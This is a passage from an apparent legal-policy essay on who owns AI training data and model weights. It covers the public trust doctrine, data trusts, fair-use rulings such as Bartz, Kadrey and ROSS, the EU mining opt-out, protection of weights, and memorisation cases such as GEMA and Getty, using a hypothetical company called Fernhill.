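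The Mono Lake ruling suggests a duty to look after records too. *Data Deserts and the Duty to Document* explains that freedom-of-information laws entitle people to documents but not to information, so they have no remedy when an agency never wrote anything down. For example, nobody has reliable figures on how many American prisoners are in solitary confinement. The paper proposes requiring agencies to create the datasets that public oversight needs. The public trust doctrine would support that duty only in part. A trustee's duty to preserve a lake can fairly extend to preserving a dataset, but an order to start counting prisoners would go well beyond the ruling, because Mono Lake already existed.

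Some records, such as court files that name victims and children, should not be open to everyone. Sax's requirement that trust property stay available to the general public would do harm if a judge applied it literally to them. Illinois could remove the names before releasing the files, or put the same limits on every firm that trains on them.

### Personal data

Fernhill's conversations with its customers are the part of its data that most resembles what Huq describes. They may record where customers live, what illnesses they have and what they plan to buy. No state has title to these conversations. Huq makes the Lockean argument that because many people create the data together, they should hold title to it together. That argument has the same weakness as the public's labour claim to language. It might justify giving Fernhill's customers a share, but it does not explain why the city should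 hold title for residents who have never used the model.

Wildlife law is a better precedent for a state claim to something that nobody owns. According to Blumm and Engel, the US Supreme Court established in 1896 that wild animals belonged to the public no matter who owned the land, although it overruled that decision on other grounds in 1979. A city could similarly say that facts about daily life have no owner. Huq uses this point to argue that a data trust would not be a taking, which would require compensation under the Fifth Amendment, because the city would not be taking the facts from an owner.

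This answer is incomplete for data that a firm already keeps secret. Baranetsky (2024), in *Growing Corporate Secrecy*, points to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court found that trade secrets could be constitutionally protected property. A collection can therefore have an owner even though the individual facts in it do not. But the case also helps Huq. It concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to the government, and the Court thought disclosure could be a taking if officials had promised secrecy, but not if the company had known beforehand that they might disclose the data. By that reasoning, a city could defend its ordinance much more easily for conversations that Fernhill collects after it passes than for those the company already has.

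A trust would also have to survive a free speech challenge. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about drug companies' use of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on data that depended on its content and on who was using it. A ban on training facial recognition systems might be such a restriction. Huq replies that *Sorrell* limits the state as a regulator, whereas a state that owns data can choose its customers. He cites a 2013 decision that let Virginia deny citizens of other states access to its records. But Virginia's officials had made or collected those records. If a city could declare itself the owner of Fernhill's files and then restrict their use, it could get around *Sorrell* by calling its regulation ownership. Judges would probably look at who had collected the data.

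Private control of this data impairs public use less clearly than private control of a harbour would. The public never had access to Fernhill's conversations, and most customers would strongly object if it did. Huq is mainly concerned with what companies do to people with the data, such as exploiting their weaknesses or deepening inequality. Such practices are good reasons to regulate Fernhill, but the city could forbid most of them without owning anything.

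The state might also abuse the trust. Private custody protects against this to some extent, and Huq points out that tax and social security agencies already have a great deal of personal information. But he also suggests giving a local trustee, who would be a state official, the exclusive ability to access the data. Giving one official access to a city's conversations would be a serious risk, even if the files stayed on Fernhill's servers. A trustee who could conduct audits but had no right to read individual conversations would be safer. Some of Huq's conditions would also draw the trust into politics. For instance, he suggests that social networks might have to show that their design does not help spread false political information, which would leave officials to decide what counts as false.

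If a trust overcame these objections, a judge could order Fernhill to explain how it had used the conversations, stop a forbidden use, pay fines or delete files. The judge could not order it to delete what the model had already learned from those files.

### The scraped web

The state has no title to the web pages that Fernhill copied. Under Roman law, visitors to the shore had to respect the houses on it. An author's copyrighted page resembles such a house, while the facts on the page and works in the public domain are more like the shore itself.

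Under *Lamprey*, Minnesota's public could use a lake whoever owned its bed, so a similar right to use the web might not require public title. Such a right would mostly work against authors, because it would outrank a page owner's right to refuse crawlers. A start-up that needs data would benefit, but an illustrator would lose her right to refuse, and Fernhill would gain as much access as anybody else.

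Another difficulty is that the doctrine developed for natural resources, while the web was made by people. Huq thinks this difference is easy to overstate. He argues that Chicago's lakebed was valuable because of the commercial investment around it, and that social life is a "natural" activity that gained value when it moved online. This explains where the value came from, but a cookery blog, unlike the lake, would not exist if someone had not made it. His reply works better for the patterns of English, which do not depend on any one author, though Fernhill has not stopped anyone from using them.

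The public domain is the most promising part of the web for a trust claim. The publisher Eric Eldred tried one in the late 1990s in *Eldred v. Reno*, his challenge to a law that lengthened copyright terms, including those of existing works. The case materials that his supporters posted online include the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Illinois Central*. The comparison was reasonable, since Congress had kept works in private hands that would otherwise have passed to the public. The trial judge rejected it, holding that the doctrine applies to navigable waters and not to copyrights, and the Supreme Court upheld the longer terms in 2003.

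A judge could still apply the doctrine where a government controls access to public domain works. Suppose a state university owns two million old books that are out of copyright and gives Fernhill the sole right to scan them. That right keeps other firms and readers from scanning the books. The judge could let them do so, much as she could open the court files. She would have no similar basis for making Fernhill hand over its crawled dataset, because no government granted Fernhill that data.

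State ownership of ordinary web pages would also threaten speech more than state ownership of location data would. Officials could set the terms for reusing journalism and political argument, including criticism of themselves. A state that owned everyone's published writing would have more power than the stationers' guild whose monopoly Locke opposed.

### Privately made weights

Illinois could revoke the railroad's grant because the lakebed had belonged to the public all along. No government gave Fernhill its weights, so a legislature has no grant to repeal. Cases about private land also give little support for applying the doctrine to weights. California could stop a landowner from filling in his tidelands because the public's right was older than his title. The public had no earlier right to the weights, which did not exist until Fernhill trained the model.

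Arnold raised oysters in a common river, and his claim would have closed part of the riverbed to other people. Fernhill arguably made its weights from common material too, but its control of them does not close any public pages. The comparison is stronger if Fernhill has signed exclusive deals with forums and archives, because those deals do restrict access to the source material. A judge should then look at the deals, since cancelling them would restore public access without affecting the weights.

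A state that wants the weights themselves can pay for them, as Shiras recommended to Illinois. After *Monsanto*, a secret file of weights very likely counts as property under the Fifth Amendment. If a buyer would pay five times Fernhill's annual revenue for the model, compensation would be $50 billion, or $100 per person for a public of 500 million. The state could then publish the weights or run the model as a public service. A law requiring Fernhill to hand over the file without payment would probably fail, however much the public had contributed to the data.

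Less drastic orders might survive. Kapczynski (2022) has recovered several largely forgotten Supreme Court cases in which judges rejected trade secret claims that conflicted with the public's right to know, even at the height of laissez-faire. An article summarised by The Living Library describes how regulators can release trade secrets to noncommercial users while keeping them from competitors. A state could use that approach to let safety researchers examine Fernhill's model under confidentiality rules, relying on its ordinary power to protect the public rather than on a trust. An order about what the model may output would be more vulnerable, since only a state that owns the data can use Huq's reply to *Sorrell*.

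The doctrine fits weights much better when a government makes them. If Illinois trained a model on its own records, using its own computers, it would hold title to the weights, and selling the only copy to Fernhill would be the closest AI equivalent of the grant of 1869. A judge could apply Field's conditions directly. If the sale failed them, she could order Fernhill to return a copy to the state and could cancel Fernhill's right to exclude others. She could do little to stop Fernhill from secretly keeping a copy, but because weights are nonrival, the public could still use the model.

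## What copyright lets owners and the public do with training data

The public trust doctrine has little effect on someone who writes an ordinary web page. Her main legal right is copyright, which lets her stop others from copying what she wrote. Legislators and judges have limited that right in several ways, and most lawsuits over training data are about how far those limits extend.

### A property right with built-in limits

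American copyright gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce her work, adapt it and distribute copies. The Constitution lets Congress grant such rights for a limited time "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Copyright's official purpose is to encourage people to create works for the public, and the author's reward is a means to that end.

Copyright has a long time limit, usually the author's life plus 70 years in both the United States and the European Union. If a blogger is 30 in 2026 and dies at 85, her posts will stay under copyright until the end of 2151. Older American works are protected for 95 years from publication. Dashiell Hammett's novel *The Maltese Falcon*, published in 1930, entered the public domain on 1 January 2026, so Fernhill can now train on it without permission.

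Nobody can copyright a fact or an idea. In the leading case, *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the publisher Feist copied telephone listings from Rural, a small phone company in Kansas that had refused to license them. About 1,300 entries in Feist's directory matched Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers. The US Supreme Court ruled for Feist anyway, because names and numbers are facts and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. Some lower courts had protected the "sweat of the brow", the work of collecting information, but the Supreme Court held that work without originality earns no copyright.

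Fernhill may therefore use the list of ingredients in a recipe, but the blogger owns her story about her grandmother's kitchen. Under *Feist*, Fernhill also would not get a copyright in the dataset just because its engineers spent months filtering it, though it might get one for an original selection of pages.

To learn the facts on a page, Fernhill has to copy the whole page. According to the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2025), developers usually copy material into a dataset, reformat it and process it during training, and this is generally illegal unless an exception applies. Whether the finished weights also contain copies is a separate dispute.

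### The four factors of fair use

In the United States, developers rely on the fair use exception. It is a defence, so the copier has to prove it. The statute lists four factors. Writing for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, Judge L. Felipe Restrepo (2026) explained in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* how judges apply them.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges call a use transformative if its purpose differs from the original's, and they treat this as a matter of degree. The Internet Archive lost a case over its free e-books because it offered them for reading, the same purpose the publishers had. A commercial use is less likely to be fair, but many fair uses make money.

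The second factor is the nature of the work, so copying a technical manual is easier to justify than copying a novel. Under the third, judges ask whether the copier took more than the purpose required, so copying a whole work can be fair if the purpose requires it. The fourth is the effect on the market for the work, including the market for adaptations. Judges consider both the harm the defendant caused and the harm that would result if everyone did the same. They weigh all four factors together, and the Supreme Court has warned them against simplifying the task with fixed rules.

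### Two rulings about books

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in cases against developers that had trained AI models on books without permission. Both found the training to be fair use on the facts before them, but for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and kept them in a permanent digital library. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He found that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair, and noted that the writers did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair, because each scan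 replaced the paper copy. But he found that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies, and he ordered a trial over them.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on copies of their books taken from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria also called the training highly transformative, but he thought that market harm mattered more. The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests found that it could not produce more than about 50 words from any of them. Chhabria thought they had missed a better argument, that a model trained on books can flood the market with competing ones. He wrote that machine-written mysteries would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie's books but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. Since the authors had offered almost no evidence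 of such harm, he ruled for Meta, and he stressed that the decision affected only those thirteen people.

The judges also differed over piracy. Alsup treated the pirated library as a wrong in itself. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, so the piracy did not decide the case. Under Chhabria's reasoning, Fernhill might escape liability for training on a pirated book, while Alsup would at least hold it liable for keeping the file.

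After Alsup let the writers sue on behalf of other copyright owners, Anthropic faced damages of $750 to $150,000 per work. It agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees, and authors often have to split that with their publishers. It received final approval in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Only a small fraction of the seven million files led to a payment, because many were duplicates and the settlement left out books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time.

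The payment of about $3,100 per book is about twenty times the $150 that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for writing a novel. Anthropic was paying for how it got the books, not for training on them, which Alsup had already held was fair use. If it had bought a second-hand copy of each book, it would probably have owed the authors nothing. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to delete or share any model.

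### ROSS and the Westlaw headnotes

The first American appeals court ruling on AI training involved a much smaller company, ROSS Intelligence, which three University of Toronto students founded. ROSS built a search engine for lawyers that took questions in plain language. It returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy, and wrote no text of its own.

ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's article *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use*. ROSS then paid a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, graded from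 great to irrelevant. The contractor's staff turned thousands of headnotes into questions because it was "an easy way" to frame the questions.

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS shut down its service the next year. Judge Stephanos Bibas at first left the dispute to a jury, but he later revised his opinion and ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*).

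ROSS argued that nobody could own the headnotes, since they restate what judges have written. Montgomery-Reeves disagreed, because the editors had to choose which points to cover and how to phrase them. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court got the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be stated in only a few ways. The objection has some force, since stating a legal rule leaves a writer much less freedom than telling a story. The court left open whether Thomson Reuters can own a headnote that repeats a judge's words exactly, because none of the 2,243 did.

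*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the opinion's fair use analysis factor by factor. The first factor favoured Thomson Reuters because both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law. ROSS had put a training step in between, but the court found this "minimally transformative, at best". The second slightly favoured ROSS because headnotes are mostly factual. On the third, ROSS argued that it had used only about 22,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or 0.08 per cent. Bibas had accepted a similar argument, but the appeals court held that ROSS had taken more than it needed. The fourth favoured Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

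*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), a post on the legal scholar Matthew Sag's website, calls Bibas's first finding puzzling because he accepted that ROSS's users never saw a headnote. The appeals court responded by looking at the finished product. Under that approach, the result for Fernhill could vary from page to page. Its model's cooking advice serves the same purpose as a cookery blog, but the business letters it drafts have nothing to do with why a novelist wrote the novels in its dataset.

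Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the case. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, sees it as a warning to AI companies in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), published before the ruling, lists ways in which ROSS differed from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: its AI generated no text, the headnotes were not very creative, and it competed directly with the company whose work it copied. A developer of a general chatbot can point to each of these differences, but it will have more trouble with the court's reasoning that a training step does not change what a product is for.

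### Which losses count

The fourth fair use factor is the part of copyright that most resembles Locke's proviso, since both depend on whether a taking left somebody worse off. The judges in the book cases read it very differently. Alsup counted only losses from copies of the authors' own books, and compared their fear of new competitors to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought the comparison unhelpful, because one person teaching children to write cannot fill a market the way a model can. Under his theory of market dilution, competing works count as a harm even when they copy nothing.

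In a May 2025 report, which does not bind judges, the US Copyright Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm, while admitting that this was new territory. It also counted lost licence fees where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. The Office thought that noncommercial research would usually be fair use, but that copying vast numbers of works to produce competing material would often not be, especially if a company had obtained the works illegally.

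Lost licence fees are the hardest of these losses to justify counting. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but Alsup and Chhabria both refused to. In the transcript of the Third Circuit hearing, *Thomas Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), ROSS's lawyer called the argument circular, because any copyright owner could say she would have charged for a use, so no use would ever be fair. The licensed baseline for the proviso is circular in the same way. The Copyright Office's condition helps a little, since an existing market is better evidence of lost fees than an owner's claim that she would have charged. But it also means that each licensing deal a cautious developer signs makes it harder for the next developer to claim fair use.

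The illustrator has lost $15,000 a year in income since Fernhill's model appeared, and she gets $2,000 a year of value from using it. Each test measures her loss differently.

| Test | What it counts | Illustrator's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup's reading of the fourth factor | Sales lost to copies of her pictures | $0 if the model never reproduces them |
| Market dilution | Sales lost to competing pictures from a model trained on protected work | Up to $15,000 |
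| Lost licence fees | What she could have charged for training | $3,000 |
| Proviso, compared with no model | All her gains and losses | $13,000 |
| Nozick's proviso, without losses from competition | Her remaining gains and losses | None: she gains $2,000 |

The dilution figure is a maximum because the baseline is a market without the copying, and that market might still include an AI model. Suppose Fernhill could have trained a weaker model on public domain and licensed pictures, and she would have lost $9,000 of work to that lawful competition. Then the copying cost her the other $6,000. An author would need evidence about the effects of a model that nobody built, which may be one reason the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had so little to show.

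Fernhill also cannot excuse its copying by pointing out that nine other firms copied the same pictures. Judges ask what would happen if the conduct became widespread, so they compare the present market with one in which no firm copied the pictures. The excuse also fails under Nozick's proviso.

The two tests treat other people's gains and losses differently. The start-up that now has to pay $50 million for data could complain about Fernhill under the proviso but not under the fourth factor, which protects only a copyright owner's market. Judges sometimes weigh the public's gains from copying against an author's loss, which Gordon would not allow under the proviso. The illustrator could therefore lose in court because the model is useful to millions of students, and still have a sound complaint under Gordon's proviso.

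### A public claim to the text of the law

The benefit to the public counted heavily in the case where Restrepo explained the four factors. ASTM, a nonprofit organisation, writes technical standards for construction and other industries, and earns about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling them. Governments often adopt these standards by naming them in a law without printing the text. Philadelphia's building code, for example, adopts a model code that requires steel pipe piles to meet ASTM's standard A252. A builder has to read ASTM's document to know what the law requires.

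UpCodes, a for-profit start-up, posted ten of these standards online without a licence, free to anyone with an account. ASTM asked for an order to take them down while the case went on. A trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit upheld the refusal in April 2026.

The first three fair use factors favoured UpCodes. ASTM publishes standards to promote the best current practice, while UpCodes publishes "only what the law is". It posts old versions when the law still refers to them, which was true of nine of the ten standards. The standards are factual. UpCodes needed all of each one, including the parts that are formally optional. For example, A252 allows a pipe's wall to be at most 12.5 per cent thinner than its nominal thickness, but builders find the resulting minimum thicknesses in a table in the optional appendix.

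Restrepo found the fourth factor evenly balanced. Free copies are an obvious substitute for paid ones, and some ASTM subscribers had looked at them on UpCodes, but ASTM did not show how many had cancelled. Sales of the old versions had already dropped once ASTM updated them. The court also weighed the benefit to builders, residents, and reporters and citizens who want to debate the rules against the risk that ASTM might write fewer or worse standards if it lost too much money. ASTM may still win at trial with better evidence.

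The public's claim here rests on need, because people must obey the law and cannot do so without reading it. That claim would not extend to every useful text. ROSS told the Third Circuit that *UpCodes* required a ruling in its favour because its product also helped people find the law, but headnotes are not law. At the hearing, Montgomery-Reeves asked whether ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, and its lawyer agreed that it could. The court wrote, in a line that Brinsa quotes, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Grotius's example of the man who must dig on his own land first makes much the same point.

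Fernhill could rely on *UpCodes* to defend training on building codes, and perhaps on the standards they adopt, but not on novels. The case also would not help a member of the public get access to Fernhill's weights unless a government made the model part of the law. If a city let Fernhill's model decide who gets a building permit, for example, applicants would have an argument for seeing the rules the model applies. That argument would be stronger than any based on their having contributed to the training data.

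### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has an exception for training and similar uses. It permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find such things as "patterns, trends and correlations". Research organisations may do this for scientific purposes with any work they can lawfully access. Under Article 4, anyone else, including companies, may do it too unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the right. For material on the public web, the reservation should be machine-readable.

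Courts disagree about what form an opt-out must take. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that a plain sentence on a website might be enough, while an Amsterdam court wanted a signal that software can act on. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* describes this as the difference between a declaration to people and an instruction to machines. A photographer who writes "no AI training" at the foot of her page might be protected under the Hamburg view but not the Amsterdam one. The EU exception for text and data mining also applies by default unless the owner opts out, which is hard on people who post on sites they don't control.

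Like Company, the publisher of a Hungarian news site, sued Google Ireland in the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. According to the law firm REVERA, a user had asked Google's chatbot to summarise an article on the site about the singer Kozsó's plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton, and it produced a summary. A Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

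Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court, said in his opinion of 3 November 2026 that the Court should not answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He nevertheless said that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

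Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, accepts that training involves copying, so developers need the exception. Under international copyright law, an exception may cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder. Szpunar concludes that the exception meets these conditions when it covers training. The last two conditions are similar to the fourth factor in American law, but he applies them to the exception as a whole, so a single illustrator could not defeat it by proving her own losses and would instead have to opt out beforehand.

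Szpunar was less favourable to Google about the chatbot's answers. In his view, a publisher does not own the news, but an answer may infringe its rights if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user need not read the original. The same distinction between facts and expression appears in *Feist*, but Szpunar describes the publisher's right as protection for its investment, which American courts would not accept as a reason for copyright in facts.

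An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. The judges began deliberating when he delivered the opinion and had not ruled by early December 2026. Even if they agree with him, they may follow his advice to leave the question of training for another case.

### What a win is worth to the public

If an American court holds that all of Fernhill's training was fair use, Fernhill owes the 50 million contributors nothing under copyright for that training. In Hohfeld's terms, Fernhill has gained a liberty, and so has everybody else. The start-up may also copy public pages and train on them, which could save it the $60 million that illustrators would have charged. But no website has to let the start-up's crawler in, and Fernhill has no duty to share its dataset or weights. The student who uses the model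 gains no say over it.

If the authors win, the money goes to people who own copyrights and can enforce them. An American author must register a work with the Copyright Office before suing over it, and one who registers too late cannot claim the damages set by statute that made *Bartz* so expensive. Hardly any bloggers or forum users register their work. If 400,000 of Fernhill's contributors owned 500,000 registered works and Fernhill settled at the *Bartz* rate, it would pay about $1.55 billion, which is less than two months' revenue. The other 49.6 million contributors and people who never wrote online would get nothing.

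Judges can also order a company to stop using infringing copies or to destroy them. If a judge applied such an order to a model, the public would lose the use of it, and the authors could demand payment from Fernhill in exchange for not enforcing the order. Nothing in copyright law would lead a judge to order Fernhill to publish the weights as compensation to the public.

European law leaves the public in a similar position. A rightsholder who opts out can refuse permission or try to negotiate a licence. If she does not opt out, Fernhill can train on her work and owes nothing in return, whether it publishes its model or sells access to it.

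A judge deciding fair use could give some weight to what a developer shares. Offering the standards free helped UpCodes, because it helped inform people about the law and made the use look less commercial. A developer that published its weights could argue that it also serves the public. But free copies of a model would make it easier for the illustrator's clients to do without her, so under the dilution theory, publishing the weights would also count against the developer on the fourth factor.

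## What protects weights as private property

If fair use lets Fernhill copy public pages, it lets Fernhill's rivals copy them too. That does not settle whether the rivals may also copy Fernhill's weights. Copyright, trade secret law, contract, patents and the European Union's database right could each give Fernhill some right to exclude them, but legislators and judges developed all five for other purposes.

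### Five possible legal bases

Copyright would help Fernhill most, because it binds even people who have no contract with the company. But it requires a human author. Chesterman's *Good Models Borrow, Great Models Steal* describes intellectual property as a framework for rewarding only human creativity. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused copyright for a picture because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as its only author. Fernhill owns the copyright in its training code because its engineers wrote it. The weights, however, were set by the training program, and no engineer could explain why a particular weight has its exact value.

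Fernhill could argue that its engineers are like photographers, who are authors even though they do not choose the colour of each dot. In 1884 the US Supreme Court held that a photographer was the author of his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he had arranged the pose, the clothes and the light. Engineers likewise choose the data and the design of the model. But the photographer's choices were visible in the portrait as his own expression, while the engineers were trying to make a model that predicts text well, and American copyright does not protect a system just because it works. After *Feist*, the cost of training is not a basis for copyright either. British law is more promising for Fernhill, since it treats the person who arranged for a computer-generated work to be made as its author. However, this rule has mostly come up in debates about what models produce, and a judge would first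 have to accept that a file of weights is a literary work.

Meta has already relied on copyright to protect model weights. In early 2023 it gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within days someone posted them publicly. Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove a tool for downloading them, but no judge had to decide whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights.

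Trade secret law fits weights much better. It covers information that is commercially valuable because it is secret, as long as the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't require creativity, and the protection has no expiry date. Fernhill could sue an employee who took the file to a competitor, and the competitor too if it knew where the file came from. But the law only stops people from getting a secret wrongfully, so Fernhill would have no claim against a rival that trained an equally good model on its own. If the weights spread across public websites, they stop being secret. Fernhill could still sue the thief, but probably not someone who downloaded the file after it had spread.

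Fernhill's contracts can forbid customers to resell access or train a competing model. A developer that publishes its weights can also attach a licence, as Meta did when it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission to use later Llama models. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so Meta's terms don't bind a student who gets the weights from a friend without accepting the licence. If copyright covers the weights, though, she infringes it by copying them outside the licence, even if she never read the terms.

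Patents cover inventions, so Fernhill could patent a new way of training but not the numbers that result. Google, for example, has a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models. A patent lasts about 20 years, and the inventor has to publish the method in return. A patent on a training method is hard to enforce against a rival that trains its models in private. In 2025 an American appeals court ruled in *Recentive v. Fox* that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not a patentable invention.

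The EU's database right gives 15 years of protection to anyone who invests substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the contents of a database. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing fixtures, that money spent on creating the data does not count. Training creates the weights, so its cost probably doesn't count either. The entries must also be useful separately, like the addresses in a directory, and a single weight is useless on its own. Fernhill's dataset is more likely to qualify, but only if Fernhill is a European company.

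Fernhill's position therefore depends on whom it wants to stop.

| Who | Trade secret | Contract | Copyright, if it covers weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker who steals the file | Yes | No | Yes |
| An employee who gives it to a competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger who downloads it after a leak | Probably not | No | Yes |
| A customer who trains a model on its answers | Doubtful | Yes | No |
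| A rival who trains on the same public pages | No | No | No |

Fernhill relies day to day on a locked server and its terms of service to protect its weights. If the weights leaked, only copyright would clearly help, and Fernhill may not hold a copyright in them.

### How a model memorises a text

Fernhill's weights may also contain other people's property. A model can memorise a text, meaning that training imprints the text on the weights strongly enough for the model to reproduce it. Researchers call recovering the text "extraction".

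Suppose the words of a popular song appear on thousands of pages in the dataset, while a blogger's recipe appears once. Each time the training program reaches the song, it adjusts the weights to make each correct next token more likely. After training, the model may give each correct token a probability of 99 per cent. If the song is 200 tokens long and the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities, it will produce the whole song about 13 per cent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times). At 99.9 per cent per token, that rises to about 82 per cent. If the software always picks the likeliest token, it will produce the song every time. For the recipe, the model may give each correct token a probability of 50 per cent, and random picking will almost never produce the whole text.

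A model's weights file contains only numbers, so nobody could find a song by reading it. But those numbers can make the model likely to output the song. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that copyright law has never had to decide whether that makes the file a copy.

Critics of the idea that weights contain copies of training works point to the size of the weights, as giovanh did for Stable Diffusion. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on copyright, cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight, or 450 megabytes for a model with a billion weights, and concludes that models cannot store entire works verbatim. At the same rate, though, Reflection's Beam, with 501.3 billion weights, could store about 226 gigabytes. That is far too little for all of its training data, but enough for more than 400,000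 novels of half a megabyte each. The estimate shows that a model cannot have memorised most of what it was trained on, but it could still have memorised a particular song.

### Munich and London

In November 2025, judges in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether weights contain copies, a week apart.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The Munich Regional Court found that two of OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and that this was copying, even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities. The probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100 per cent, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, but the court held that storing lyrics does not further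 the analysis the exception is meant to permit.

Commentators disagree about how much training the ruling allows. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the exception covered making the dataset but not the training itself. *GEMA v OpenAI* (Open Future, 2025) says that the exception does cover training unless the model memorises the works. The model has probably not memorised the pages of most of Fernhill's 50 million contributors, so on Open Future's reading those contributors have no claim unless they opted out.

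Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that GEMA's evidence concerned output that ChatGPT could be induced to write, and that the court only assumed what this output revealed about the weights. But if the software cannot search the web and the prompt does not contain the lyrics, an exact copy of a song almost certainly came from the weights. The objection is stronger when a user needs hundreds of attempts or has to type in half the song first.

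The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI had trained partly on photographs from the agency Getty Images. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself, which it could not show had happened in Britain. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", because making the weights in Britain would have been illegal. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She wrote that the model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in IRIS Merlin, a European legal database) and described the weights as the product of patterns learned in training. Getty had not argued that the model stored any of its pictures, according to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

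The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich judges had evidence that a model had reproduced particular lyrics, while nobody in Smith's case claimed that the model contained the pictures. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its photographs nearly exactly, Smith would have faced a harder question.

Both rulings may change on appeal. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a new question on which reasonable lawyers might differ. If Getty wins, it might be illegal to import into Britain any model trained abroad on unlicensed works, even one that had memorised nothing, so its win could affect more models than GEMA's did.

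In 2026 the same Munich judges went further, ruling for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. They barred Suno from reproducing six compositions through memorisation in its model and from copying them for training in the United States, Conventus Law reports. They applied American law to the American training and rejected fair use.

### The European and American courts

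The Court of Justice could settle the question for the whole EU, but it will probably not do so in *Like Company v Google*. Szpunar's opinion discusses "the trained model in itself" in a hypothetical section on which steps of training involve copying, and he advised the judges to leave that section aside. One reason was the lack of evidence about Google's training data. According to the Court's press release, he also pointed out that the case rests on publishers' rights over the online use of their articles, and training is not an online use. If the judges take his advice, the Munich appeal will be the more direct test of whether weights contain copies.

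Szpunar's questions at the hearing had already alarmed the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz. In IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he compares a model to someone who reads a text in one country and recites it in another. The recital may infringe copyright, but he thinks it is separate from the reading, and that treating the patterns in a model's weights as copies would wrongly merge the two acts. The comparison helps explain where the copying happened, but it fits the weights less well, because a company can duplicate and sell a file of weights, which it cannot do with a person's memory.

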